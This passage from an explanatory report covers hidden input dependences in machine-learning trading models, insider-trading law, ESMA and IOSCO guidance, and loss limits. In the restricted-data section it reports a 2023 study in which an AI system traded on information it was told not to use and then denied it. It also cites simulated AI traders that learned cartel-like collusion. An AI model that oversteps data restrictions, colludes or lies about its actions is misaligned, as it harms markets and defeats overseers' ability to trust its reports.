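Selling can then spread the losses to models that don't use the source that started the fall. When one model reaches its loss limit and sells, it lowers prices and pushes other models with the same holdings towards their own limits. On the day of the United story, four other large American airlines fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest points, according to Carvalho and colleagues. Marshall and colleagues tested how well United's price changes predicted later changes in other airlines' prices. The test statistic was 93.7 before the trading halt, compared with 1.1 to 3.1 on the surrounding days. Removing all United data would not have protected a model that traded other airlines.

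Hall's main historical parallel is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. In the years before, hedge funds and banks had hired mathematicians to pursue similar trades. As more money goes into the same trades, each fund has to borrow more to keep up its returns, which makes it more vulnerable to a shock. LTCM's risk estimates also left out earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987. The shocks came from financial crises in Asia and Russia, and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The case is good evidence that crowded trades are dangerous, but the crowding came from similar human strategies, not from hidden inputs to learned models.

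The evidence Hall cites on AI traders themselves comes from simulation. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that simulated AI traders learned to earn almost as much as a full cartel in some conditions, although they weren't designed to collude. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid. Hall also expects wider use of neural networks to make traders' behaviour more alike over the medium term, but calls this an intuition and accepts that diversity might increase at first. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

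Separate firms could acquire the same hidden exposure through shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) warned in 2025 that growing use of generative AI could make financial institutions critically dependent on outside providers. If many funds score headlines with the same company's language model, an update that lowers its scores for news about banks could lead them all to sell bank shares on the same morning.

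### Nonpublic information and restricted data

Insider trading under US securities law requires buying or selling securities on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with intent to deceive. As of mid-2026, no reported case had addressed insider trading by or through an AI model, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. The article suggests that regulators would examine the people around the model, including those who approved the data, knew it contained confidential material or reviewed the output. In some circumstances, the law may treat employees' knowledge as the firm's own.

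Courts disagree about what "on the basis of" means. Some require proof that the trader used the information, while others require only that the trader knowingly possessed it when trading. The SEC's Rule 10b5-1 reflects the knowing-possession standard, which is easier for the regulator to meet.

This disagreement affects the legal value of an intervention test. Suppose headlines reach the 500-stock model's server before their release, and a test shows that delaying them doesn't change any orders. That result could help the firm if a court requires proof of use, but it might not if knowing possession is enough and someone responsible for the trades knew about the headlines. Keeping unreleased headlines out of the system is safer under both standards.

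Broker-dealers and investment advisers must also maintain and enforce policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information. The SEC can take action over weak controls even if nobody traded on the information. For a firm with an incomplete inventory of its models' inputs, this may be a more immediate risk than an insider-trading case, because the SEC doesn't have to prove that the information changed an order.

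A firm can also be barred from using information that isn't material. Analysts may lawfully combine public information with immaterial nonpublic details to reach a valuable conclusion, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. But a confidentiality agreement may forbid the firm from benefiting financially from the information in any way, and data licences can contain similar restrictions. A firm could therefore breach an agreement if its model learned from a private company's deal documents and then traded a different company's shares.

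Telling a model not to use restricted data is a weak safeguard. The Mondaq article cites a 2023 British study in which an AI system reportedly traded on information it had been told not to use, then denied doing so. The trades were simulated and the model is now old. Firms can avoid relying on such instructions by limiting what a model can read. The article's suggestions include separating data by deal or contractual restriction, encrypting restricted data and requiring approval before a model can use sensitive information. A knowledge base shared by several AI agents needs particular care, because one agent might store confidential details that another later retrieves.

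### What ESMA and IOSCO expect

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026. The briefing is not binding, but it explains how ESMA interprets the binding rules. Firms have to test an algorithm after each material change, and they have to record, approve and time-stamp the change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples include replacing a data feed or outside provider and retraining a machine-learning component.

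ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If each monthly recalibration changes a random 2% of orders, a firm that compares each version only with the previous one will see a difference of about 2% each time. After a year, though, about 21% of orders (1 − 0.98¹²) would have changed at least once. The firm should therefore also compare each new version with the last one it fully tested.

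EU rules require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's trading algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm that buys an algorithm from another company remains fully responsible for it and needs enough access to understand, test and control it. If a firm outsources its trading algorithms, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend them without the provider's consent.

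The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published its non-binding *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* in May 2026. The toolkit is written for supervisors, so firms can use it to anticipate questions they may face. It suggests that supervisors survey firms about their AI inventories and their dependence on outside suppliers. According to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026), the toolkit also calls for logs of AI outcomes, explainable logic and evidence of data quality.

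A law-firm summary of the toolkit on Mondaq lists three factors that determine how closely a supervisor might examine a system: its complexity, the level of human oversight and the harm it could do. IOSCO's scale of oversight starts with systems where a person decides whether to use each output. It then moves to systems that wait for approval, systems that act unless someone objects, and finally systems that act without human involvement. IOSCO warns that people may rely too heavily on AI and fail to supervise it properly, so a manager's daily sign-off on the 500-stock model's orders would be weak evidence of oversight if the manager never rejected any.

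Neither regulator's guidance is binding. ESMA's approach to retesting depends on firms knowing their inputs, because a firm that doesn't know it uses a particular feed can't recognise that replacing the feed is a material change.

### Whether inputs must be understood

Hall observes that we predict people by understanding how they react, not by interpreting the firing of their neurons. Similarly, a firm could learn to trust a trading model by testing how it reacts, even if nobody can follow its internal calculations. The case for such testing is stronger because attribution scores can give a convincing explanation that is wrong. Hall adds that one simplified explanation may fit several subtly different models.

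Behavioural tests cover only the situations someone tries. If a decision is f(Z, W) and the tester doesn't know Z exists, the tests may vary W thousands of times while Z stays the same. The tester would then learn nothing about how the model reacts to Z. Hall proposes searching for extreme or misleading cases, because neural networks may not respond smoothly to small changes. Such a search can find surprising reactions to known inputs, but it is much less likely to find an input that the test environment leaves out.

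The comparison with people also supports controls on inputs. Investment firms rely partly on knowing how their traders behave, but they also restrict which documents traders can see, because a trader with inside information might behave predictably and still break the law.

In the speech, Hall calls for continued testing, limits on losses, human oversight and a kill switch, which stops the model immediately, in addition to behavioural tests. Hall also holds managers responsible if the model behaves differently from its simplified explanation. A safer option is to use deep learning to find a trading signal and then put that signal into a simpler, more predictable model, which Hall understood firms to be doing already.

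A firm can reasonably trade with a model whose calculations nobody can follow if the firm knows what information can reach the model and has limited the possible loss. Trading without knowing where the model's information comes from is harder to defend, because the firm can't check whether it has the right to use that information or notice when the sources change.

### Deciding what to do with a dependence

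| Decision | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Keep | The builders declared the source and intended this use, the effect remains with correctly dated data, and the firm has the right to use it |
| Declare and monitor | The source was undeclared, but it is lawful and available in live trading, and someone can explain what it measures and check it for changes |
| Constrain | The source appears lawful and useful, but nobody can fully trace it or predict when it will fail, and a limit can keep the possible loss affordable |
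| Remove | The information is missing in live trading, outsiders can influence it too easily, or it adds too little to justify the cost of checking it |
| Do not deploy | The source may contain information the firm has no right to use, or the firm can neither remove nor limit a dangerous dependence |

The validator first checks whether the firm has the right to use the source, because profit cannot make up for lacking that right. The validator then checks whether the information is available in live trading, whether anyone can explain it, and how much the firm could lose if the source failed.

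The inventory for the 500-stock model left open whether the headlines' time stamps were accurate. Suppose the validator now discovers that the program also sends each headline's time stamp to the language model, an input nobody had declared. The validator sets every time stamp to noon and changes nothing else. Over 300 past trading days, the orders change on 90.

To find out why, the validator compares the vendor's archive with the firm's own record of 10,000 headlines as they arrived:

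| Number of headlines | Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 9,700 | The time stamp matches the arrival time | The model learns only the time of day |
| 260 | The vendor changed the stamp when it edited the story later | The backtest contains later information |
| 40 | The headline arrived before its stated release time | The text may have been nonpublic |

The 260 altered stamps could improve a backtest's results because editors return more often to stories that turn out to matter. Of the 40 early headlines, 28 became public before the next morning's purchases and 12 did not. Those 12 are the most serious problem, since the fund could have bought shares on information that other investors didn't yet have. Using the other 28 may still breach the terms of the subscription.

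The firm first decides not to deploy the model. It blocks the early headlines, asks its lawyers to review any past trades that might have used them, and has the vendor correct the subscription. Removing the time stamps alone would not solve the problem, because the headline text arrived early.

The builders then restore the original stamps and repeat the backtest for the period covered by the firm's own records. Setting the stamps to noon now changes the orders on only nine of the 300 days. The Sharpe ratio is 0.81 with the stamps and 0.80 after the builders refit the model without them, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

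The second decision is to remove the time stamps from the language model's input. The program still uses them to hold back headlines until their release. If the time of day had reliably improved the forecasts, the firm could have kept it as a declared and monitored input, because it is lawful to use and available in live trading.

### Controls during live trading

Some dependences remain after this process. The inventory also did not establish whether the vendor's data fields contain estimates from the vendor's own models. Suppose the vendor won't say how it calculates one volume field, but the licence permits its use and the field seems to improve the forecasts. The firm decides to constrain its use of the field.

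The fund can run a copy of the model without the field, alongside the original but without trading, and compare the orders it would have placed with the original's each day. If the builders refit the copy without the field, it can also replace the original when the field fails, just as the survey-only model could replace the one with the lorry count.

Suppose the live model and the copy disagree on an average of two of the 50 purchases each day, and the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. They would disagree on seven or more on about 0.45% of days, so an alert at seven would cause about one false alarm a year.

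Alerts on the source itself should cover missing data, repeated values, late arrivals and changes to the vendor's definitions. These simple checks can miss a serious break. The lorry count still varied by the usual amount after the delivery company redrew its routes, so a check on how much it varied would not have detected the change.

Checking the correlation between sources works better. The lorry count and the survey normally have a correlation of 0.63. If the firm sends an alert when the correlation over 30 independent days falls below 0.3, it will catch about 95% of complete breaks, with a false alarm in roughly one check in 85. The model would still trade on bad data for up to six weeks, so the firm also needs to limit how much it can lose in the meantime.

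Suppose the fund has $100 million and puts $2 million into each of its 50 purchases. If two purchases, worth $4 million together, depend on the vendor's volume field, a 30% fall in both stocks would cost $1.2 million. That fall would be similar to the worst falls in the other airlines on the day of the United story. A firm willing to lose $1 million in such a fall would have to limit its purchases that depend on the field to a total of $1 million / 0.3, or about $3.3 million. That allows about $1.7 million for each of two stocks, or $480,000 for each of seven.

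The limit covers all the affected stocks together, because a separate limit on each order would let the total grow with the number of stocks. The estimated loss also depends on the assumed fall in price. If both stocks fell by 76%, as United did, the loss on $3.3 million would be about $2.5 million.

Setting the limit in advance is safer than relying on a quick sale. An investor whose stop-loss order sold United shares at $3 missed the recovery to $10.92 the same day. Selling also became much more expensive during the fall. Marshall and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices reached 4.62% at 11:00, about 55 times its level ten minutes earlier. Hall warns that similar stop-loss rules can make many traders sell at once.

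EU rules already require hard blocks, which stop orders that exceed set limits on price, value or volume, and ESMA says traders must not be able to override them on their own. ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which warn staff at a lower threshold and can be overridden. The fund could use a soft block at $2.5 million of exposure to the volume field and a hard block at $3.3 million. Both limits should apply to the total when the program splits a large order into smaller ones.
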